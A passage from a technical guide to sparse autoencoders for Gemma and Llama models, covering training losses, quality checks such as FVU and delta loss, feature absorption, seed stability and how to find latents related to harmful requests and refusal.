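θ′ = C θ

The matrices W_enc and W_dec do not change. With the new constants, every pre-activation and every threshold is C times as large as in training, so the same latents are active. Their strengths are also multiplied by C, and the reconstruction is on the scale of the raw activations.

This makes strengths hard to compare between SAEs. A strength of 30 corresponds to 0.3 during training if C was 100 at that site, but to 3 if C was 10. Researchers can tell whether 30 is high for a particular latent by comparing it with the same latent's strength on other text.

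### The JumpReLU objective

Gemma Scope's SAEs trained to minimise this loss, averaged over tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents on the token, and λ is the penalty for each one. Activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, setting λ to 0.0006 produced SAEs with an L0 of about 50. The rescaled activations have an average squared length of 1, so a latent there had to reduce the squared error by more than 0.06% of that average to lower the loss.

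Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead of the number of active latents. The sum is easier to train on because it changes smoothly, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that it harms the reconstruction. If the correct strength for a latent is 2, an SAE can lower its penalty by returning 1.9. Counting the active latents avoids this because each one adds λ to the penalty, whatever its strength.

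### Training a threshold without an ordinary gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program calculates how a slight increase would change the loss, and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for a JumpReLU threshold. Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.8. If the threshold rises to 1.81, the latent is still active at strength 2.0, so the loss stays the same. The loss changes only when the threshold crosses 2.0, where it jumps. The gradient is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump itself, so the threshold would never move from its starting value.

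Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by considering the average loss over many tokens. Pre-activations differ from token to token, so raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on the few tokens whose pre-activations lie just above it. On each of these tokens the squared error usually rises, but the SAE saves λ. Averaged over all text, the gradient is:

∂E[L]/∂θ = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

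Here z is the latent's pre-activation, and p(θ) is the probability density of z at the threshold, which measures how many tokens a small change in the threshold would affect. I is how much the squared error would rise if the latent switched off. The vertical bar means that I is averaged only over tokens where z equals θ.

No token in a batch will have a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so the program uses those within a narrow window around it. If the window has width ε and the batch has N tokens, the estimate is:

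gradient ≈ (1 / Nε) · Σ (I − λ), summed over the tokens in the window

Suppose λ is 0.0006, and two tokens out of 4,096 fall within a window of width 0.001. Switching the latent off would raise the squared error by 0.0002 on one and 0.0004 on the other. Subtracting λ from each increase and adding the results gives −0.0006, and dividing by 4,096 × 0.001 gives a gradient of about −0.00015. A negative gradient means that raising the threshold lowers the average loss, so the program raises it, and the latent stops firing on these borderline tokens. If both increases had been well above λ, the program would have lowered the threshold.

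The researchers get this estimate by using a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial derivative. The SAE computes its output with the true JumpReLU function, but when calculating gradients, the program treats the jump as a steep slope spread over the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that their version of the estimator gives exactly the estimate above.

The window must be wide enough to contain many tokens but narrow enough to exclude those too far from the threshold to be informative. If it is too narrow, the estimate is noisy, and Lieberum and colleagues found that thresholds could then fail to train, leaving an SAE that wasn't sparse. A width of 0.001 worked well at all the layers and sites they tried, which again depended on having rescaled the activations.

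A latent's threshold should settle at roughly √λ if the latent's direction doesn't overlap with those of other active latents. In that case, switching the latent off at strength θ adds θ² to the squared error, and the gradient is zero when θ² = λ. For λ = 0.0006, the threshold would rise from its initial value of 0.001 to about 0.024. The team increased λ from zero over the first 10,000 steps to keep the penalty from dominating training before the SAE had learned anything useful.

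In this scheme, only the thresholds respond to the sparsity penalty. The encoder and decoder weights learn entirely from the squared error.

### How OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope

Llama Scope trained its SAEs with TopK, which kept exactly 50 latents per token. This made a sparsity penalty unnecessary, so the loss was just the squared error. Llama Scope made three changes to the standard method.

OpenMOSS first changed how the rule ranks latents. A latent's effect on the reconstruction depends on its strength and the length of its decoder direction. Suppose latent A has strength 3 and a direction of length 0.5, while latent B has strength 2 and a direction of length 1. Ranking by strength alone puts A first, though A adds a vector of length 1.5 to the reconstruction and B adds one of length 2. Most developers avoid this problem by resetting every direction to length 1 after each training step.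 OpenMOSS instead let the lengths vary and ranked latents by strength times length.

The evidence that this works better is weak. In the team's comparison, the standard version explained at least five percentage points less of the variance in the activations. The team suspected that errors in its implementation of the standard version caused the gap, and left the question for later work.

The evidence is better for their second change, reducing K gradually. With K fixed at 50 from the start, some latents stayed inactive for much of training, and inactive latents receive no gradient. In one such SAE, at layer 15, these latents did not begin to fire until about a third of the way through training. The team instead started with K at 4,096 and lowered it to 50 over the first 10% of the steps. Almost all latents then fired at least occasionally throughout training. Both SAEs ended with the same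 error, but the one trained with the gradual reduction reached it sooner.

After training, the team replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, chosen so that an average token would activate 50 latents. This turns each SAE into a JumpReLU SAE, in which a latent no longer switches off just because others are stronger, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The variance explained hardly changes. Gemma Scope's training, by contrast, adjusted a separate threshold for each latent.

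OpenMOSS also reversed its rescaling and set every decoder direction to length 1, adjusting the encoder to compensate. The strength of a latent in Llama Scope is therefore the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, as in Gemma Scope.

### Hitting a target L0

With the original JumpReLU loss, developers control L0 only indirectly, through λ, so they have to train SAEs with several values of λ and measure the L0 of each. TopK avoids this because developers set L0 directly.

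Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already shown that a different penalty could give JumpReLU SAEs the same convenience:

λ(‖f(x)‖₀ / L* − 1)²

The penalty is zero when the number of active latents equals the target, L*, and grows as the number moves away from L* in either direction. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained with this penalty ended up close to their target number of active latents and reconstructed activations about as well as before.

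McDougall and colleagues used a version of this for Gemma Scope 2, so they could choose each SAE's target L0 in advance. Their formula is:

λ(2 / L*)(‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

According to the paper, the factor 2/L* makes the penalty about as steep as the original one when the number of active latents is twice the target. But the printed formula has a slope of 4λ at that point, while the original penalty has a slope of λ. A factor of 1/(2L*) would give exactly λ, so the fraction may be a misprint. Anyone reproducing the training should check this before reusing a λ value from the first suite.

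### Removing latents that fire too often

Some latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these are usually hard to interpret. They made up fewer than 0.06% of the latents in the 131k-latent SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined. But because they fire so often, 70 of them would account for at least seven of the active latents on an average token.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in 2025 why the original L0 penalty allows latents that fire very often. L0 is the sum of how often each latent fires. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to the sum, and 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand together add the same amount. Training will therefore favour one very frequent latent if it helps the reconstruction more than 500 rare ones.

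Their remedy was to add a term that grows with the square of the frequency. In outline, the penalty becomes:

λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ / s)

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, and s sets the frequency at which the extra term begins to matter. If s is 0.1, the extra term raises the penalty by only 1% for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens. It doubles the penalty for a latent that fires on 10% of tokens and multiplies it by six for one that fires on 50%. The researchers kept the original term because squared frequency alone would penalize rare latents too little. Training would then push all latents towards similar frequencies, and the SAE would lose its rare latents as well as its very frequent ones.

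On SAEs with 131k latents at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, the penalty removed most of the latents that fire very often and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK SAEs.

McDougall and colleagues combined a strong penalty of this kind with their L0 target. In the residual-stream SAEs they measured, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens.

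It is unclear whether this penalty is an improvement. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that very frequent latents might represent something real that nobody has learned to interpret. They also thought the penalty might split one such latent into several less frequent ones that are just as obscure. Automated interpretation gave the penalty some support, since SAEs trained with it tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs when the researchers weighted each latent's score by how often it fired. But these scores could rise even if the new latents matched the model's own concepts less well, and the team had not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering.

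The main consequence for safety researchers is that they can't use Gemma Scope 2 to tell whether Gemma 3 has a direction that is active on a large share of tokens. For example, a model might represent throughout a conversation that it is talking to a user. An SAE from this suite would have to split that information among several latents or omit it.

### Keeping general latents general

A sparsity penalty can also cause absorption, in which a latent with an obvious meaning fails to activate on obvious examples. Suppose a model represents crime with one direction and fraud with another, and both are present whenever it reads about fraud. An SAE could activate a crime latent and a fraud latent, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also learn a single latent whose direction is the sum of the two and leave the crime latent off, which gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of λ. Training favours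 the second solution because its penalty is lower. Someone who used the crime latent to search for crime would therefore miss the fraud cases.

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, makes the cheaper solution less attractive. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. A Matryoshka SAE might have to do this with its first 1,000 latents, then with its first 4,000, and finally with all 16,000. The loss adds up the errors:

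L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the crime latent is among the first 1,000 and the fraud latent isn't, the smallest reconstruction has a large error when the crime latent is inactive on a text about fraud, so it is usually better to keep the crime latent active and let the fraud latent add the detail.

Google DeepMind used this method for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues write in the announcement that it helps SAEs find more useful concepts and corrects flaws in the first suite. Smith and colleagues had earlier described it as a small change to the loss that seemed to reduce absorption substantially.

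Matryoshka SAEs also order their latents in an informative way, whereas the order in the first Gemma Scope is arbitrary. Low-numbered latents take part in every reconstruction, so they should tend to represent broader concepts. McDougall and colleagues relied on this order when they used latents from single-layer SAEs as the starting point for dictionaries that span several layers.

### Training on the model's predictions

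Squared error depends only on the size of a reconstruction error, even though some errors hardly affect the model's later computation and others of the same size change its answer. An SAE can therefore use latents to reconstruct large but unimportant parts of the activation and miss small parts that matter.

For a few of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage of training to address this, known as end-to-end finetuning. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the running model and compared the model's predictions for the next token with its normal ones. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, became part of the loss:

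L = (MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β sets how much weight the predictions get. The factor α puts the two terms on the same scale. If the reconstruction error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.05, α is 4, which raises the KL term to 0.2. The two terms then have equal weight when β is 1, and the developers don't have to find a new β for each layer.

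The training program treats α as a constant when it calculates gradients. This is essential because α times KL almost exactly equals MSE, so the loss stays close to MSE whatever β is, and the predictions affect only its gradient. Researchers therefore can't tell from the loss whether the predictions are improving, and should record the KL divergence separately during training.

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step has to run forward and backward passes through the rest of the language model, and stored activations can't replace those passes. That is a good reason to do most of the training the ordinary way and use end-to-end training only briefly at the end.

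The extra term rewards an SAE for preserving information that affects the model's next-token prediction. A model may also represent something that has little effect on that prediction, such as the possibility that a request is harmful, and the extra term does little to make the SAE preserve it. An SAE trained only on reconstruction could therefore be better for detecting what a model represents.

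### Making SAEs for chat models

In 2024, Google DeepMind trained SAEs on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using text that contained hardly any chat. Lieberum and colleagues reused the web pages and other ordinary documents they had used for the base model. They put the marker that opens a user's turn before each document and the marker that opens the model's reply after it. The SAEs were not trained on the model's own replies, where behaviours such as refusal appear.

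For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues had each Gemma 3 chat model reply to prompts from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then continued training the base model's SAEs on activations from these conversations.

Starting the chat SAEs from the base SAEs made training faster and L0 more stable. It also made the two sets easier to compare. Because each chat SAE begins as a copy of a base SAE, latent 500 in one should usually correspond to latent 500 in the other, unless finetuning has changed its meaning. Researchers can use this to look for differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 3.

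This shortcut could leave too few latents for concepts that occur only in chat, because a base SAE has already used its latents for concepts in ordinary text. To investigate this, Smith and colleagues trained some SAEs for Gemma 2 9B from scratch on chat data alone and finetuned others from Gemma Scope. Before finetuning, they reset a share of the latents in some SAEs to random values, to free them for new concepts. They also tried stopping the original training early, so that the total number of steps matched that of an SAE trained from scratch.

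The main test was how well the latents could identify harmful requests. Finetuning and training from scratch both improved on the 2024 chat SAEs, and neither was clearly better. Resetting latents made no significant difference on this test and lowered the automated interpretation scores. Without resetting, finetuning from the base SAEs gave slightly higher interpretation scores than finetuning from the 2024 chat SAEs. Adding the test's harmful prompts to the training data didn't noticeably help.

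Smith and colleagues therefore recommend training an SAE on ordinary text first and then finetuning it on a small amount of chat. They warn that their test may have been too noisy to reveal small differences, and it covered only one layer of one model. The recommendation is still sensible because training from scratch on chat at the scale of Gemma Scope would take billions of tokens of conversation, and the chat model would have to generate a large part of them.

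## Checking that an autoencoder fits the model and the text

An SAE returns a list of active latents for any activations of the right length, so a researcher has to check separately whether the list means anything. According to McDougall and colleagues, researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. It is best to run several checks, because each catches faults the others miss. The quickest checks test how close the SAE's reconstruction is to the true activation and how well the model works when the reconstruction replaces it.

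### Delta loss

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Delta loss is the increase in average loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activations. The table shows the calculation of delta loss for the last three words of "the dog chased the ball", using invented probabilities.

| Next token | Normal p | p with the SAE | Normal loss | Loss with the SAE |
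|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ball | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Average | | | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The delta loss is 0.92 − 0.77 = 0.15. Since e^−0.15 is about 0.86, the model gives the right token about 14% less probability than before, on geometric average.

### Fraction of variance unexplained

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares activations directly, without running the rest of the model:

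FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over tokens. A perfect SAE scores 0. An SAE that returned the average activation for every token would score 1, and a worse one can score more than 1.

Suppose three tokens have the activations (10, 0), (10, 4) and (10, 8), and the SAE returns (10, 1), (9, 4) and (9, 7). The squared errors are 1, 1 and 2, which sum to 4. The average activation is (10, 4), and the squared distances from it are 16, 0 and 16, which sum to 32. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 4/32 = 0.125, so the SAE explains 87.5% of the variance.

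Llama Scope also reports "explained variance", but its formula divides by Σ‖x‖² without subtracting the average. In the example, Σ‖x‖² is 380, so the same reconstruction would score 1 − 4/380, or 98.9%. Returning the average, (10, 4), for every token would score 91.6%, even though it keeps no information about how the tokens differ. Llama Scope's percentages therefore can't be compared with Gemma Scope's FVU unless one of them is recomputed with the other's denominator.

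For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues computed both measures on about two million tokens, excluding special tokens. They found that running the SAE and the model at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision made a negligible difference, so low precision is unlikely to explain a bad score.

### Why errors in the residual stream cost more

A single attention layer or MLP contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream, so errors in reconstructing its output matter less. Suppose the stream has a squared length of 100 and an MLP's output has a squared length of 4. If an SAE's squared error is 20% of each squared length, the error is 20 for the stream and only 0.8 for the MLP's output.

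Lieberum and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma Scope, where FVU was similar at all three sites but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found it again in Gemma Scope 2. But in Llama Scope, He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than the others, even on delta loss. They suspect that each MLP or attention part outputs only a fragment of some concepts, which makes its SAE harder to train. The argument about small contributions also applies to Llama, so something about those SAEs must have outweighed it, but nobody has established what.

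A delta loss is most informative when compared with that of another SAE at the same site. Another useful comparison is the loss when the average activation replaces the true one. Lieberum and colleagues note that this replacement raises the loss far more in the residual stream than at a single attention layer or MLP. A delta loss of 0.1 could be a small part of that increase in the residual stream but most of it at an MLP, in which case the MLP's SAE would be nearly useless.

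Transcoders should be checked separately from SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, they raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs did at the same L0, whereas an earlier result on GPT-2 small showed the opposite.

### From base models to chat models

Anyone who uses a base model's SAEs to study refusal needs to know whether those SAEs work on the chat version. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by having the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies and reconstructing the activations with SAEs trained on either the base or the chat model. The base SAEs did almost as well as the chat SAEs on delta loss but were further behind on FVU.

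This comparison slightly favors the base SAEs, because the chat-model SAEs, like the base SAEs, were trained on ordinary documents rather than on replies. An SAE trained on real conversations might have outperformed the base SAEs by more.

Zhengfu He and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama, using about 4,000 conversations. The wide residual-stream SAE at layer 15 had a delta loss of 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model, with the same L0 on both. The SAEs at other layers also transferred with little degradation, except at the last layer, where the SAE works on activations just before the model turns them into predictions.

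The lower figure for the chat model doesn't mean that the SAE suits it better, because the text differed as well as the model. He and colleagues attribute the result to chat being less sensitive to errors in the activations. In newer models, SAEs trained on the base model may not work on the chat version, as happened with Gemma 4 E4B.

Delta loss is particularly misleading on user prompts. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base SAE sometimes improved the Gemma chat model's predictions of these prompts. They attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write replies, not to predict what users will type. FVU is therefore the better check for harmful requests, which are user prompts. The calculation should exclude the tokens that mark the start of the user's turn, because their activations are unusually large.

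### How a low loss can hide a missing concept

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing concepts, and also adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. An SAE that missed the new concepts would have a worse FVU but nearly the same delta loss, which could explain the gap between the two measures on Gemma.

Refusal could be one of these concepts. Suppose that 2% of a model's replies are refusals, that replies average 200 tokens, and that an SAE omits whatever makes the model refuse. The probability of the first word of a refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which raises the loss on that word by ln 9, or about 2.2. The later words hardly suffer, because the test uses a fixed text and the model can see that a refusal has begun. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is:

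2.2 × 0.02 / 200 ≈ 0.0002

That increase would be too small to notice next to a delta loss of 0.09, even though a model running on these reconstructions would have largely stopped refusing. If every reply in the test were a refusal, the increase would still be only 0.011.

Neither transfer test measured refusal separately, so researchers studying refusal need their own test. They can measure delta loss on only the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests. They can also let the model write its own replies with the reconstruction in place and count how many requests it still refuses.

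Some experiments avoid this damage by adding the error, x − x̂, back to the reconstruction, which leaves the model's output unchanged. This is a sensible way to study one latent at a time, but it doesn't help when the autoencoder has no latent for a concept. If the information about refusal is in the error, for example, the model will still refuse normally, but the refusal can't be traced to any latent.

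### Other languages and longer texts

An SAE can fit its model well on average and still fit poorly on the text a researcher wants to study. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on separate parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. The team suspects the Europarl result arose because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. A researcher searching for harmful requests in Polish should therefore first measure delta loss and FVU on Polish text. Otherwise, when a latent is inactive, the researcher can't tell whether the request is harmless or the SAE handles Polish badly.

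SAEs can also fit less well on texts longer than their training documents. Llama Scope's training documents stopped at 1,024 tokens, so He and colleagues tested the layer-15 SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The decline in fit had levelled off by the end of these documents and was mild enough that the SAEs should still be usable at that length. The test gives little evidence about much longer texts, such as the record of an AI agent's work over several hours.

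Very short texts cause the opposite problem. In Gemma Scope, reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and then rises quickly, so testing an SAE on ten-word prompts will understate its error on longer texts.

Another check is to count how often the latents fire. When training Llama Scope, He et al. accepted about 10% of latents never firing in 100,000 tokens, and aimed for fewer than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. These are rules of thumb, and a wide SAE will have more latents that never fire in a sample of that size. A large difference from the published L0 is easier to interpret. If an SAE with a published L0 of 50 activates 400 latents per token, the activations probably come from the wrong layer or model.

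### Feature splitting and absorption

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual latents mean what they seem to mean. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then compared each probe with the most similar latent in each of Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs with 16k or 65k latents.

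Some SAEs divided a letter between two latents, an example of feature splitting. In one layer-0 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 105, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on those that start with a capital "L". This does little harm if the researcher finds both. To look for a split, a researcher can train a small classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and compare the results. Chanin and colleagues counted a split if adding the second latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches.

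Absorption is harder to notice. In a layer-3 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to stand for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085, which stands for that word, fires instead. Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as similar in direction to the "starts with S" probe as latent 6510 is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

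The researchers confirmed this by switching latents off. On "short", switching off latent 1085 did far more to stop the model naming the right letter than switching off any other latent. After they removed the part of latent 1085 that pointed in the probe's direction, switching the latent off had no significant effect, so that part had been carrying the information about the letter.

This is the shortcut described earlier for crime and fraud, in which an SAE saves a latent by merging a general concept into a specific one. To isolate the cause, the researchers trained a toy SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present.

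They measured how common absorption is with this ratio:

absorption rate = absorbed cases / cases that the probe classifies correctly

A word counted as absorbed if the probe got it right, all the letter's main latents missed it, and a single other latent accounted for most of the effect. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including the study's own SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. The true rate is probably higher, because the definition excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the effect. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

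Matryoshka training should make absorption less common in Gemma Scope 2, but researchers still have to check for it. Spelling is an unusually tidy concept, and nobody knows whether harm-related latents have more or fewer gaps than spelling latents. A latent for weapons could fire on crossbows and grenades but not on "gun", which might have its own latent. The weapons latent's page on Neuronpedia wouldn't reveal this gap, because it displays text on which the latent fires. Researchers can look for such gaps by collecting examples of the concept independently, including the most ordinary ones, and reading those on which the latent doesn't fire.

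### Whether another training run would find the same latents

Training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If SAEs found the concepts that a model really uses, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with only the seed changed. They paired each latent in one SAE with its best match in another, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

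Two SAEs with 131k latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32k latents for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. If one SAE has no latent for a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

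Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, although this test compared only decoder directions. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With JumpReLU, the kind of SAE in Gemma Scope, about 60% were stable and 3% to 5% unstable. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but in the main TopK setting it levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

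Removing the unstable latents also hurt reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. Many unstable latents represented details of spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The difference from the 30% for Llama probably comes from the SAEs and models rather than the matching method, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider SAEs, and their Llama SAE was eight times as wide and covered an MLP of a much larger model. Most of the released suites are closer in size to the Llama experiment, so 30% is the safer estimate for them.

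Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same part of the activation space, though their individual directions differ. Each SAE seems to divide a shared region in its own way. If so, studying a group of related latents may be sounder than studying any one of them.

Users of the first Gemma Scope can't repeat this test without training SAEs. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the suite started from the same seed. Latents in neighbouring layers may therefore be similar partly because their SAEs shared a seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the four layers with the widest choice of SAEs. A researcher who finds a promising latent in one of these SAEs can look for its match in an SAE trained from another seed.

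### Comparing an SAE with random directions

Comparing seeds shows whether training gives consistent results, but not whether those results are better than chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in two ways. The first uses artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features are far more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK found only 43% of the true features, and JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (a TopK variant that sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per token) found only 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones, which is a concern for anyone looking for a rare, dangerous feature.

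The artificial problem may be harder than the real one in one respect, because its features share only 100 dimensions, where random directions overlap about five times as much as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But real features are correlated, while the artificial ones occur independently, and the researchers expect the correlations to make real features harder to find.

The second experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. The table gives the results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

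| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

In a control experiment by Shi and colleagues, SAEs with decoders kept near their random starting values did almost as well on automated interpretation as fully trained SAEs.

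The version with its decoder kept near the random start can still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a similarity of 0.6 with another direction chosen in training. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The fully random decoder is a fairer test, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

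Across 30 comparisons on the two models, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than random baselines in all 30, but did significantly better on probing in only 21 and on editing in only 20. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

The probing result matters most for safety work. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who picks the best of 131k latents for "harmful request" should therefore test that latent on new examples and compare it with the best latent from an SAE with random directions.

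As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still got high interpretation scores, but few reappeared with a new seed. Comparing latents across seeds can therefore reveal meaningless ones that have convincing descriptions.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench is a public set of standard tests for comparing SAEs. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) reports five SAEBench measures for Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so the scores in the table illustrate the scale of each measure and aren't targets for the released suites. Higher scores are better in every row, including absorption, where a high score means little absorption occurs.

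| Measure | What it tests | L0 of 20 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Whether general latents still fire on specific cases | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| Explained variance | Accuracy of the reconstruction | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can identify a concept | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a concept's latents disrupts a probe for that concept | 1.0 | 17.6 |
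| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents can eliminate a misleading cue and keep the useful information | 22.8 | 28.5 |

The scores don't rise together. Increasing L0 from 20 to 160 barely changes sparse probing but raises targeted probe perturbation from almost nothing to 17.6. Absorption and sparse probing are the main scores to check for detecting a concept, and the last two rows are the ones to check for removing it. SAEBench also includes automated interpretation and the editing test from the random-baseline experiment.

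Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to reduce absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." so that related concepts would occur together less predictably. At an L0 of 20, this improved the absorption score from 90.8 to 94.6. At an L0 of 80, it lowered the score slightly, so the benefit seems limited to very sparse SAEs.

None of these measures is about safety. A good SAEBench score is a reason to try an SAE, but it can't replace a test on the model, language and behaviour that a researcher wants to study.

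### A short checklist

The first four checks take little time and apply to the whole SAE. The last three apply to the latent a researcher wants to rely on.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| FVU and L0 on the text to be studied | Both close to the published figures | FVU near or above 1, or L0 several times the published figure |
| Delta loss on the model's replies | Close to that of other SAEs at the same site | Close to the loss from using the average activation |
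| Behaviour with the reconstruction in place | The chat model refuses the same requests as before | Refusals disappear, even if delta loss is low |
| Other languages and long texts | Slightly more error than on short English text | Much more error, or a jump in L0 |
| Independent examples of the concept | The latent fires on nearly all of them | It misses ordinary cases, and a more specific latent fires instead |
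| Another seed, where available | A latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 | No close match |
| Random baseline, on new examples | The latent clearly beats the best one from a random SAE | The two do about equally well |

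## Finding latents related to harm

An SAE in one of the released suites has between 16,000 and a million latents, so researchers need a way to search for those related to harm. They can quickly search the labels on Neuronpedia for words such as "weapons". A more reliable method is to run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and look for latents that activate differently on them. Either search can return a latent that is active on dangerous-looking text for a reason the researcher didn't have in mind.

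### Four things a latent may track

Suppose a latent fires on "How do I build a bomb?" but not on "How do I build a shed?" It may track a dangerous topic, a harmful request, the model's decision to refuse, or surface wording such as the word "bomb". These occur together in ordinary harmful prompts, so a researcher needs prompts that separate them. In the table, "yes" means that a latent tracking the thing named in the column heading should fire.

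| Prompt and outcome | Topic | Request | Refusal | "Bomb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I build a bomb?" The model refuses. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same request with a jailbreak. The model answers. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "When did the first atomic bomb explode?" The model answers. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "How do I make a bath bomb?" The model answers. | No | No | No | Yes |
| "How do I trick my grandmother into changing her will?" The model refuses. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
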